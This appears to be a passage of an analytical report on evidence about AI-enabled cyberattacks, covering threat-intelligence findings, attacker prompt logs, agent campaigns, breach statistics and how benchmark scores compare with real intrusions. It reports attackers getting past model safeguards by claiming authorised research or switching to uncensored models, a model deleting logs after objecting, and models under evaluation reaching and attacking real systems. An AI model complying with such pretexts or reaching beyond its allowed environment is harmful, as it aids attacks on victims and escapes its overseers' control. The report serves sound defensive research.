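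Google had evidence of how some other attackers in its May report used Gemini. APT45, a North Korean hacking group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits worked. Google also saw attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude Code that contains knowledge from more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases. A test of the same model without such material could underestimate what these attackers can do. But attackers' most common use of AI was still research and troubleshooting.

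The September 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* emphasized autonomy in its subtitle, *From Prompting to Autonomy*. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks. CyberInsider describes a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch, in under six hours, a large operation to steal login credentials.

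In late October, Google warned in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) of "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks. These are programs for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Kidwai explains in *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (2026) that the user only has to supply a target and an objective. A planning agent then divides the work among other agents, which look for exposed files, probe login pages and change their internet address if a security system blocks them.

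Google wrote in the title of its November 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that this activity "crosses a significant threshold". That same month, Google described the break-in that its analysts believe involved no human at any stage.

Google changed what it meant by "autonomous". In May, its main example of autonomous attack orchestration was PROMPTSPY, in which a model chooses which button to press on a phone. By November, Google used the word for systems that carry out whole attacks. Part of the apparent trend towards autonomy therefore comes from this change in meaning, although attackers' tools did change too.

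Google's claims about novelty are also mostly about how attackers work. According to Kidwai, stolen or exposed logins and unpatched software are still the best ways in. Kidwai adds that attackers exploited more than 20 zero-day flaws in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month a year earlier. AI may well have contributed to the increase, but the figure counts all exploited zero-day flaws, whether or not attackers used AI.

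### Prompt logs from attackers' computers

Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied prompt logs it had collected from attackers' computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini et al., 2026) describes the collection as "a significant corpus". The hackers had accidentally exposed the material online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

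The logs contained three main kinds of activity. Some attackers used AI to write malicious software, others used it to run criminal operations on a larger scale, and many used it to look for software flaws. Some of the people looking for flaws may have been doing legitimate bug bounty work.

The models' safeguards "did not provide much protection". Most attackers got what they wanted, usually by claiming they had permission. When a model refused one attacker, he or she switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. Another attacker was preparing denial-of-service attacks, and the model objected only after building the tools.

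These findings don't show how often models refuse, because a model can refuse an attacker ten times and still give them what they want on the eleventh attempt. People who gave up on AI after a few refusals would also leave short logs, which researchers are less likely to find. Still, the study supports SaferAI's simplifying assumption that attackers can get around safeguards, at least for the models in these logs. It also fits the RAND trial, where many participants met refusals but could often get past them by asking again.

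Axios reports that the hackers mostly used closed models. This doesn't mean that most attackers do, because the logs came from tools that people normally use with closed models. A study of computers running open-weight models could easily find the opposite.

Biasini and colleagues found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. Novices produced working malware, but it did little and they couldn't improve it much. Experts got the models to produce much more sophisticated work. This agrees with evidence from NeuroGrid, where experienced teams gained the most from AI.

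### The break-ins at Mexican government agencies

The Israeli company Gambit Security recovered files from servers that an attacker had used against the Mexican government. According to Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental*, Gambit found that a single operator broke into nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Claims Journal (2026) lists the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and Monterrey's water utility among the victims.

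VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* gives the main figures from Gambit's technical report of April 2026. Gambit recovered 1,088 prompts and counted 5,317 commands that AI executed in 34 sessions on victims' systems. Claude ran about 75 percent of the remote commands. The attacker also used OpenAI's API to analyse 305 internal servers and produce 2,597 reports.

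Gambit specifies that its 75 percent figure is a share of commands, which makes it easier to interpret than Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign. But the figure doesn't measure the AI's share of the decisions. The attacker wrote about one prompt for every five commands the AI executed, which suggests that a person was steering the attack fairly closely.

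Claude at first warned the attacker about malicious intent. It also objected to requests to delete logs and command history, according to SC Media, but the attacker got past this by claiming to be doing authorised security research.

Other sources confirm only part of Gambit's account. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Anthropic investigated the claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This is strong evidence that the attacker used Claude, since Anthropic has its own logs and little reason to admit it falsely. But SC Media says the tax authority and the electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. They may be right or just protecting their reputations.

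OpenAI's account is also hard to reconcile with Gambit's. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI noticed the user's attempts to break its rules and said its tools had refused to comply. Gambit says those tools produced thousands of reports with plans for the next steps of the attack. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI's models refused openly malicious requests but analysed data that looked harmless.

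### The campaign against more than 1,200 websites

In September 2026, Gambit reported that another group of criminals was using Cairn, a free program for running AI agents. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge then searched the internet for Cairn control panels that their owners had left open. Fagerland found more than 20 that probably belonged to attackers, excluding those that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers (*Inside Cairn*, 2026).

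A Cairn user gives each project a starting point and a goal. The agents then alternate between deciding what to try next and posting what they find on a shared board, where the user can add hints. An outsider who finds an open panel can therefore see the targets, the agents' progress and whether they have reported reaching the goal.

Fourteen of the panels, with more than 1,100 attack projects between them, seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking operator or group. The operator or group appeared to want lasting access to online shops and their payment systems. According to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026), the campaign began on 25 September and targeted more than 1,200 websites.

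Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reports break-ins at websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins. Fagerland hadn't named the victims, so Reuters reviewed the hacker's Cairn activity to identify them. Deere told Reuters it had taken remedial action after the incident. Reuters couldn't establish how much data, if any, the hacker took.

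The published costs are consistent but measure different things. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives about $5 per project, and Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) gives about $5,000 for the whole campaign, which is roughly the total for more than 1,100 projects at about $5 each. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) gives $50 "per attack", which fits the other figures only if it means the cost per successful break-in, or $5,000 divided by 100.

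In *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний*, Antipov (2026) names DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Code as the tools used in the attacks. Claude Code can run other companies' models, so its use doesn't prove that a Claude model did any of the hacking.

### Why the number of targets matters

Investigators rarely know how many targets an attacker tried. Victims call them after a successful break-in, while a failed attempt looks like the automated scanning that every website receives. A hundred known break-ins could come from 200 attempts by a system that usually works, or from 100,000 attempts by one that almost never does. The Cairn panels recorded failures as well as successes, so they allow a rough estimate of the success rate:

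**100 companies ÷ 1,200 websites ≈ 8 percent**

This figure mixes companies with websites, and a company can own several sites. Both numbers are minimums. The operator had also chosen the targets. According to a typical task, automated checks had confirmed that the sites were real shops that accepted orders. The rate therefore applies to working online shops of a certain size, and might be very different for banks or government agencies.

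The number of attempts may be even more informative. In its ransomware model, SaferAI assumed that each gang makes 200 attempts per year without AI, and its simulated experts' estimates went no higher than 712, even with a much stronger AI. This operator targeted more than 1,200 sites in under four weeks. Attacking an online shop can take much less work than a full ransomware attack, so the comparison doesn't refute SaferAI's estimates. But it suggests that cheap agents can increase attempts far more than the simulated experts expected.

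A smaller Cairn campaign had a much higher success rate. Mirko Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, reports on research by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and gained access or took data at 10 of them, a success rate of at most 53 percent. Unit 42 thinks, with moderate confidence, that the attackers were gathering intelligence for China.

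The attackers often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal, but some operations ran for more than 50 hours. One task included network addresses and shared passwords collected beforehand. More effort per target could explain much of the gap between 53 and 8 percent. The two campaigns also had different goals, and lasting access to a payment system is harder to get than a few user records.

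Unit 42 also identified the models. Thirteen operations used Zhipu's GLM 5.2, eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash and four used DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neither company's models refused. This is close to the information needed to check a test score, but even a success rate for each model would be misleading here, because the attackers switched to Pro for targets that had resisted Flash. Pro could therefore have the lower success rate even if it is better at hacking.

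The attackers mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords and old, published flaws. Unit 42 concludes that AI increased the volume of attacks but not their complexity. At least one Cairn user was an exception. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026) describes how that user's agents exploited a zero-day flaw in a medical imaging application after a day of failed attempts.

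A list of targets can also be mistaken for a list of break-ins. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three exposed servers that the security company TrendAI analysed. On one, attackers used the free program CyberStrikeAI to divide an attack among 44 agents. TrendAI found reports on at least 19 organisations, but these record "validation activity", meaning checks for weaknesses, so 19 is not the number of organisations broken into.

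People did much more of the work on the other two servers. One attacker led the operation personally and used a model to speed up planning and write tools. The other, an experienced hacker, used AI only for tools and scripts. A count of "AI-enabled attacks" could include all three cases, although AI ran most of the first and had only a supporting role in the third. TrendAI doesn't know which models any of the attackers used, so none of the cases can be used to check a model's score directly.

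### Commercial interests and independent confirmation

Most of these investigators sell protection against the attacks they describe. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes a Google security product in the same sentence that warns about autonomous attacks. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* notes that Gambit announced $61 million in funding the week before it published the Mexican case. These commercial interests give the companies a reason to publish the most alarming cases and describe them dramatically, but they don't make the findings false.

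Repetition in the press or in another firm's report adds little. Check Point's account of the Mexican case, for example, retells Gambit's findings. A second source is valuable when it has its own evidence:

| Finding | First source | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSPY uses Gemini to control phones | ESET | Google analysed the malware and found further functions |
| An attacker used Claude against Mexican agencies | Gambit | Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts |
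| AI agents broke into over 100 companies' websites | NorForge | Reuters reviewed the activity; Deere acknowledged an incident |
| Attackers use Cairn | Gambit | NorForge and Unit 42 found further cases |

Reuters's account is only partly independent of NorForge's, because both relied on records from the same control panels. If the agents falsely recorded a success, both could have counted it, although Deere's response makes it very unlikely that the whole campaign was imaginary. The claim that AI helped discover the zero-day flaw in May rests on Google's judgement, and Talos's findings about safeguards rest on its own reading of the logs.

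Unit 42 and TrendAI both found that AI let attackers try more targets, but the weaknesses they exploited stayed much the same. The two companies studied different attackers, so their agreement adds some support to the finding. The finding is also less dramatic than a security company might like to advertise, although both companies sell protection against ordinary attacks too.

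## Counts of banned accounts and published incidents

Several people and companies have tried to find out whether attacks using AI are becoming more common. Anthropic has counted the hackers it banned, the security writer Daniel Miessler keeps a ledger of published attacks, and the American telecommunications company Verizon counts data breaches every year. Most of these counts are rising, though better detection and more published reports could be part of the reason.

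### Anthropic's banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the team included only those whose activity it knew in enough detail to describe using the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Accounts banned after one or two suspicious requests would rarely provide that much detail, so the sample probably overrepresents persistent users.

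For each account, the team summarised what the user had done, extracted the techniques from the summary, and matched them with entries in the catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, and the median account had used Claude for 16 different techniques. Some were far more common than others:

| What attackers used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84% |
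| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 55% |
| Hiding malicious code inside running programs | 30% |
| Moving from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most of this is preparation for an attack. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, the catalogue's term for moving through a network. Attackers may prefer to do that work themselves, but the bans could also produce this pattern. If Anthropic bans an account while an attacker is using it to write malware, the attacker can't use that account to get Claude's help with the next stage.

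### The risk score

The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's bad intent is, their technical skill, signs from threat intelligence, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model can contribute to the harm, and how risky the interface is |
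| Impact | 0–30 | Ratings by Anthropic's safety classifiers, and investigators' judgement of the actual or possible consequences |

Risk formulas usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, to catch cases where one is missing, such as an attacker who has built working malware but hasn't yet used it. If this attacker hypothetically scored 25 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, multiplying would give zero, while adding would give 55, well above the sample's average of 46.8.

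This scoring method is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate first, but it can give a high score to someone who never harmed anybody. The team warns that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. They also don't measure uplift.

The best-known result is that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the last six. Nearly all of these accounts were at medium risk, so the rise does not indicate a wave of dangerous hackers. Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report, *2026 DBIR* (2026), uses an earlier version of the same data, with 793 attackers. Fewer than 1 percent of them were at high or critical risk.

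Over the whole year, between a third and 56 percent of accounts scored above the line between low and medium risk, so the line must be fairly close to the middle of the distribution. Scores usually cluster there, so a rise of a few points in a typical score could move many accounts from low to medium.

A change of interface could cause such a change. Accounts that used Claude Code or the API get more points than those that used the chat window, because these tools can automate an attack. If attackers moved from chat to Claude Code during the year, as many ordinary programmers did, their scores would rise even if they did nothing more harmful than before. Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk between users of different interfaces, which suggests the effect is small. But 80 percent of the attackers used Claude Code, so there were relatively few others to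 compare them with.

Better detection could also explain part of the increase, as the team acknowledges. If Anthropic got better at spotting people working inside victims' networks, they would make up more of the sample even if their number stayed the same. The team believes the change is real mainly because attackers increasingly asked for help with live operations. Searching a network for user accounts became 8.9 percent more common and automated data theft 6.2 percent more common, while developing malware and other tools became 12 percent less common. These shifts fit the team's view, but they are modest compared with the increase from 33 to 56 percent, and better detection could produce them too.

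### Can Claude judge an attacker's skill?

Anthropic uses Claude to grade the technical skill of the attackers behind 832 accounts, based on their prompts and the tools they ran. But Claude can write pages of competent exploit code from a short, vague prompt, so it might give the user credit for its own work.

When the team removed skill from the score, the ranking of accounts stayed almost the same. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.96 (1 would mean an identical order), and the top six accounts kept their places.

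It matters more for the team's claim that an attacker's skill is a weak predictor of risk. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28. Talos had concluded from attackers' prompt logs that existing skill largely determined what AI could do for an attacker. The two findings can both be true, since Talos looked at the quality of the results and Anthropic looked at how worrying the activity was. But there are reasons to think 0.28 is too low.

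Mistakes in Claude's grades would weaken the correlation. Selection bias, where the observed cases are not a fair sample of all cases, would also weaken it. Anthropic might notice experts from the sophistication of their requests alone, but notice beginners only when they do something dangerous. If so, harmless beginners would be missing from the sample, and the beginners in it would look nearly as risky as the experts.

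The score has a similar problem with lateral movement, which the team calls the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, almost 10 above the overall mean. But the score awards points for clear intent and for being close to causing real damage. Both are true of someone who is moving through a victim's network, so the higher average partly reflects how the score is calculated.

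The ATT&CK catalogue also limits what the study can count, because it has entries for scanning a network or stealing a password but none for an AI agent that chooses its next step on its own. Guru and colleagues think the worst attackers are dangerous because of this kind of autonomy, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add it. For now, the study records the same entries for a person who asks Claude for ten separate techniques and a person whose agent links those ten into one attack.

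### Miessler's ledger of published attacks

Anthropic can count only its own users. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, describes a broader attempt, the public database *AI Hacking Incidents*, which he built because he wanted to know how much attackers really use AI. Each entry is one operation that a model provider, security firm, government or news outlet has described, and for which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. On 17 November 2026, the ledger contained 289 incidents:

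| Year | Incidents | Incidents in which AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of the incidents in the last column, was semi-autonomous in 67, and assisted a person in the other 197.

Miessler grades the evidence for each entry. In 146 "confirmed" cases, someone with direct evidence, such as the provider's logs or recovered prompts, states that the attacker used AI. In 110 "strong" cases, a credible investigator infers AI use from traces such as comments in the code. The remaining 33 cases are "suspected", such as those where the only source is the attacker's own claim.

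These grades are about whether the attacker used AI, so a "confirmed" entry need not be a successful attack. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 are the state-affiliated groups that Microsoft and OpenAI described in February of that year. All five are graded "confirmed", although neither company had connected its findings to a significant attack. The 2024 figure might have been quite different if the companies had published in 2025, or had described the groups as a single monitoring programme.

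Many entries also aren't intrusions. All five incidents from 2023 involve faked voices or faces, as do at least 10 of the 27 from 2024. Some are only attempts, such as when someone imitated the voice of the chief executive of LastPass, a password manager. Under the one-operation rule, that attempt counts as much as a campaign against 1,200 websites. The total therefore doesn't measure the number of victims or the amount of harm.

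Only 57 of the 289 incidents have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. Errors in single-source cases are less likely to come to light, though these cases aren't necessarily less reliable. An Anthropic investigation based on its own logs may be more reliable than two newspapers that interviewed the same victim. Incident databases are also selective. MIT's *Incident View*, which covers AI incidents of all kinds, carries a warning that a language model sorted its data and that the underlying reports depend on what people submit.

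The small overlap between publishers also suggests that many attacks are missing from their reports. If two publishers look for the same kinds of attacks and find few of the same cases, there are probably many that neither found. This inference is imperfect because a security firm has little reason to write up a case that a rival has already published, which also reduces overlap. Still, it would be surprising if the publishers had found most of the attacks.

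### Breach statistics

Verizon's 2026 report draws on data about victims rather than attackers. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, mostly from November 2024 to October 2025, with records from security firms, insurers and government agencies. This is by far the largest of the datasets, but Verizon doubts that victims can tell whether an attacker used AI. The report's information on AI comes from Anthropic's data on the 793 attackers it banned, so it doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's study.

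Verizon did compare what those attackers asked for with how real breaches begin. Phishing made up 44 percent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, and exploiting software flaws 32 percent. In real breaches, phishing's share was 16 percent and has barely changed in the past few years. Verizon takes this as a sign that AI may not be making phishing more successful, at least against organisations.

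This is one of the few direct comparisons between AI use and outcomes, and it deserves some weight. But a share can stay flat while the number rises. If phishing causes 160 of 1,000 breaches in one year and 320 of 2,000 in the next, its share is 16 percent in both years even though the number of phishing breaches has doubled. Verizon's breach counts can't show whether this happened, because Verizon added contributors and began to collect more data in bulk, so the counts depend on its data collection as well as on what attackers do.

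The share of breaches that began with a software flaw rose from 20 to 31 percent. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) comes close to attributing this rise to AI. It says that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours, but it also notes that the data predate the latest frontier models.

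The rise in the share has other plausible causes. The median organisation had 16 flaws to fix from the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, up from 11 a year earlier. Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of such flaws, down from 38 percent. Part of Verizon's new bulk data also concerns large extortion and espionage campaigns. If these use software flaws more than other attacks do, the new data alone would raise the share.

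A change in categories can have a similar effect. In Verizon's figures, the share of breaches that began with stolen or guessed credentials appears to have fallen from 22 to 13 percent. Verizon had added a category for pretexting, in which the attacker tricks someone with an invented story, often by phone. It calculates that the share would have been 16 percent without the new category.

Verizon also tested whether AI was helping attackers use unusual techniques. For each technique that Anthropic had observed, Verizon counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. This supports the finding of several security firms that attackers mostly use AI for familiar work. But the test can't rule out entirely new techniques, because Anthropic had used an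 existing catalogue to describe everything it observed.

In an appendix to Verizon's report, the cyber risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading its percentages as probabilities. Ransomware was present in 48 percent of breaches, but this doesn't mean that an organisation has a 48 percent chance of a ransomware attack. An attack gets into the data only if it succeeds, someone notices it, and a report reaches one of Verizon's contributors. Verizon gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for breaches, but that covers only random sampling error. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error without making the sample more representative.

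### Other counts of AI use

Two security companies have tried to count AI-enabled attacks more directly. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reports that CrowdStrike saw attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rise by 89 percent in 2025. That term describes the attackers rather than the attacks. If CrowdStrike learns that a busy group has started using AI, it could count all of that group's attacks, including those that didn't involve AI.

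An attack can also count as AI-enabled even if AI helped only a little. One of CrowdStrike's examples is LameHug, malware that a Russian state-backed group used against Ukraine and that contains instructions to a language model. CrowdStrike did not find it meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than traditional malware.

IBM reported in July 2026 that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled. This is more useful than a bare count because it has a denominator. According to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, IBM studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, each with 2,590 to 115,380 compromised records, so the figure leaves out the smallest and largest breaches. It also depends on identifying an attacker's use of AI from the victim's side, which Verizon doubts can be done.

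### Why counts are not rates

The number of published cases depends on much more than the number of attacks:

**published cases = real cases × share detected × share traced to AI × share published**

A change in any of these shares changes the count just as much as a change in the number of attacks.

Miessler's ledger has 80 incidents for 2025 and 177 for the first 321 days of 2026, which is a rate of about 201 a year. That looks like an increase of 150 percent. But the same figures fit a world in which the number of attacks didn't change at all, as this table with invented shares shows:

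| | 2025 | 2026 if reporting improved | 2026 if attacks increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Share detected | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Share traced to AI | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Share published | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Combined share | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| **Published cases** | **80** | **200** | **200** |

If the combined share had risen to 10 percent, 200 published cases would even mean that attacks had fallen by half.

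The figure of 4,000 is a guess, but a crude calculation gives a similar number. Verizon's data contain about 20,000 breaches that were not due to mistakes or to insiders misusing their access. If AI enabled a quarter of them, as IBM's figure suggests, that would be about 5,000. The calculation is crude because IBM and Verizon studied different samples and many of the ledger's entries aren't breaches. Verizon's data also cover only a sample of the world's breaches. If the real total is much higher than 5,000, the published share is below 2 percent and has more room to grow.

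There are good reasons to think the combined share did grow. Google and Anthropic publish more about AI misuse than they used to. Attackers have moved from chatbots to agents, whose logs reveal more. Miessler also built the ledger in the autumn of 2026, when recent reports were probably easier to find than those from two years earlier.

Publication delays, in contrast, probably make the rate of 201 a year too low. Anthropic's September 2026 collection included activity from the previous December, so some attacks from 2026 will become public only in 2027. Attacks probably didn't stay level, given how much cheaper and more capable AI agents became, but these distortions mean the ledger can't show whether attacks rose by 20 percent or by 400 percent.

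Proportions within the ledger are more reliable than totals. If every kind of attack is equally likely to be published, the publication rate cancels out of the proportions, and a rise from 16 to 45 percent in the share of cases where AI did attack work would reflect a real change.

Incidents aren't all equally likely to be published, since an attack run by AI is more newsworthy than a hacker asking a chatbot to fix a script. In 2025, there were about five published incidents in which AI merely assisted for each one in which it did attack work (67 to 13). In 2026, there was little more than one (98 to 79). If the real mix didn't change, the likelihood of an attack run by AI being published, relative to the others, would have had to roughly quadruple.

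Changes in what gets reported may explain some of the fourfold change, because agents leave better evidence and ordinary chatbot use is no longer news, but they probably don't explain all of it. The ledger is therefore decent evidence that attackers handed more of the work to AI, but much weaker evidence of how many more attacks there were.

### Why the record may get worse

An increase in published cases may not mean that defenders have a clearer picture of AI-enabled attacks. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on the sources of this kind of evidence, argues that defenders may lose much of what they can see over the next few years, especially of the most advanced attacks.

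Attackers can stay out of developers' logs by running open-weight models themselves. The essay says any one of three conditions would give them a reason to do so: open-weight models become about as cost-effective as closed ones, safeguards on closed models become too strict to work around, or attackers find that they don't need the best models. Some attackers have already reached this point, since the Cairn campaign that Unit 42 studied ran entirely on models from Zhipu and DeepSeek. The *AI Security 2026 Report* (2026) from Sophos, a security company, also finds that open-weight models are now capable enough for attackers to delegate engineering work to them.

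Stricter safeguards make a developer's models less useful to attackers, but they may also push attackers towards models whose use nobody can monitor. The number of banned accounts could then fall even as attacks increased.

Attacks that use open-weight models can still be detected, as the exposed Cairn control panels showed. But evidence that depends on attackers' carelessness is unreliable, especially once attackers have read about how others were caught. They can also split an operation among several providers, so that each sees only a few innocent-looking requests, or change their timing so that an AI agent looks like a person. The essay predicts that AI will get better at hiding traces of its activity.

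Free hacking tools are another source that could shrink, because their makers may stop publishing them. Anyone can read the tools' code and test what they do. Miessler's second database lists 154 open-source tools for running AI agents in attacks, and 14 of them have turned up in real operations, used by 26 groups. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the company behind one such tool discontinued it after attackers had abused it. Independent copies are still available, so attackers lose little, but researchers now have several versions to follow instead of one. Skilled attackers probably also have private tools, so tests of the public ones show only the least that attackers can do.

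Companies hold much of the remaining evidence and can choose whether to share it. Victims are also reluctant to report attacks. The essay cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15 percent of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. Many victims never investigate closely enough to learn whether AI was involved.

Suppose that real cases double from 4,000 to 8,000. Investigators still detect half of them, but the share of detected cases they can trace to AI falls from 20 to 5 percent. If they still publish half of the cases they trace, the number of published cases would drop from 200 to 100 under the formula. Someone who relied only on the published cases would wrongly conclude that the problem had halved.

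### Proposals for shared reporting

The essay proposes an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, in which AI developers, cloud companies and others would pool signs of attacks by AI agents. Pooling would help most when attackers split their work among providers, because requests that look harmless to each company may form an obvious pattern together. Anthropic already shares some findings with partners, but an exchange that served the public interest would depend less on what each company wants to reveal. The misuse database that RAND's researchers recommended would have a similar advantage.

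Pooling what companies know can't reveal attacks that none of them has seen, so the essay also recommends better forensic methods for recognising AI from the traces it leaves on a victim's systems. Investigators could then trace a larger share of cases to AI, including those that involve open-weight models. The count would jump as a result, and people could easily mistake this for a jump in attacks unless investigators also applied the new methods to old cases.

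The essay also suggests honeypots, decoy systems that defenders set up to attract attackers. A honeypot can be designed to draw out information about an AI agent, such as its goal. Its owner sees every attempt against it, including failures, so it could provide a count of total attempts, which the other sources lack. If the same decoys ran unchanged for several years, a rise in the share of visits by AI agents would be hard to attribute to better reporting. But honeypots mostly catch attackers who scan the internet for anything vulnerable, so they might miss groups that choose their victims carefully, as state espionage services do.

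## Scores and intrusions side by side

Checking a score against real attacks is simplest when investigators know which model an attacker used, but they seldom do. *AI Hacking Incidents* lacks a model name for most of its cases, and a name doesn't always identify the version. Anthropic's September 2026 collection mentions Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but each name covers several versions with different scores. A system card covers only one version, so nobody can tell which card to compare with an attack that used "Opus".

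With open-weight models, investigators can sometimes identify the exact model, but a thorough assessment may come out only after attackers have used it. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation whose findings the company could not revise or veto. It came out on 26 November 2026, after the attackers Unit 42 studied had used DeepSeek V4 Pro in August and September.

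Results from a much smaller test came out on 16 September 2026, nine days before the Cairn campaign against more than 1,200 websites began. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* (Tsarimi, 2026) describes a benchmark run by the security company Enclave. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash broke into all 11 vulnerable targets and none of the four whose flaws Enclave had fixed, at a total cost of $4.65. Antipov names the same model among the tools used in the Cairn campaign.

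These are the closest matches between a model's results and its use in the world:

| Model | Hacking result | Published judgement | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models of early 2024 | GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws with descriptions, 7% without | OpenAI: GPT-4 adds little to public non-AI tools | Five state-affiliated groups, mostly for research, translation and basic scripts |
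| Claude Mythos Preview | First to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts | Anthropic: dangerous enough to justify a defence initiative of over $100 million | Anthropic found no malicious hacking up to August 2026 |
| GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | V4 Pro got less far on a range than Claude Opus 4.6 | Concordia AI assessed one version of V4 Pro, after the attacks | Access or data theft at 10 of at least 19 organisations |
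| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11 of 11 vulnerable targets | Enclave: its best hacking model | Break-ins at websites of over 100 companies |

The first row fits the idea that scores forecast harm. GPT-4 did badly unless someone told it where the flaw was, and OpenAI's models gave the state-affiliated groups little help that required hacking skill. The other rows fit less well, since the model with the most alarming result has no reported attacks and the cheap models have many.

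The most exact matches between scores and intrusions involve no human attacker and come from several cases in 2026 in which models under evaluation reached real systems. *OpenAI-agent angrep flere enn først kjent* (Mehammer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face and four other services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents, and then a fourth that its first review had missed, in which Claude Opus 4.6 accessed a real system. *Anthropic Finds 4th Claude AI Hacking Incident Missed in Earlier Review* (Waqas, 2026) puts the number of transcripts that Anthropic later reviewed at 481 million. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 of 32 steps on The Last Ones without finishing it, so failing to finish a test range isn't evidence that a model can't get into real systems. Four cases among 481 million transcripts aren't a meaningful success rate, though, because few of those evaluations can have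 given the model a way to reach real systems.

### Five tests of the scores

A handful of matched models can't settle much, so it helps to ask several narrower questions of the wider record. Each has an answer that would support the scores and one that would count against them:

| Test | Supports the scores | Counts against them |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | An ability appears in tests some months before it appears in attacks | Attacks come first, or never follow |
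| Stage of attack | Attackers give AI the work that models do well in tests | AI succeeds mostly at work that models fail in tests |
| Attacker skill | Novices carry out the kinds of attack that uplift experiments say they can | Only experts benefit, or novices do far more than the experiments suggest |
| Novelty | New exploits appear in attacks as exploit scores rise | Exploit scores rise for years and attackers use only old flaws |
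| Model | Among equally available models, higher-scoring ones are involved in more successful attacks | Scores make no difference once availability is equal |

### Timing

| Ability | In a public test | In a real attack | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the hands-on work, with human approval | No model had finished The Last Ones | September 2025 (GTG-1002) | Attack about 7 months before the first finished run |
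| AI attacks a network with little human help | April 2026 | July 2026 (Taiwan) | Test 3 months earlier |
| AI attacks with no human at any stage | April 2026 | Reported by Google in November 2026 | Test up to 7 months earlier |
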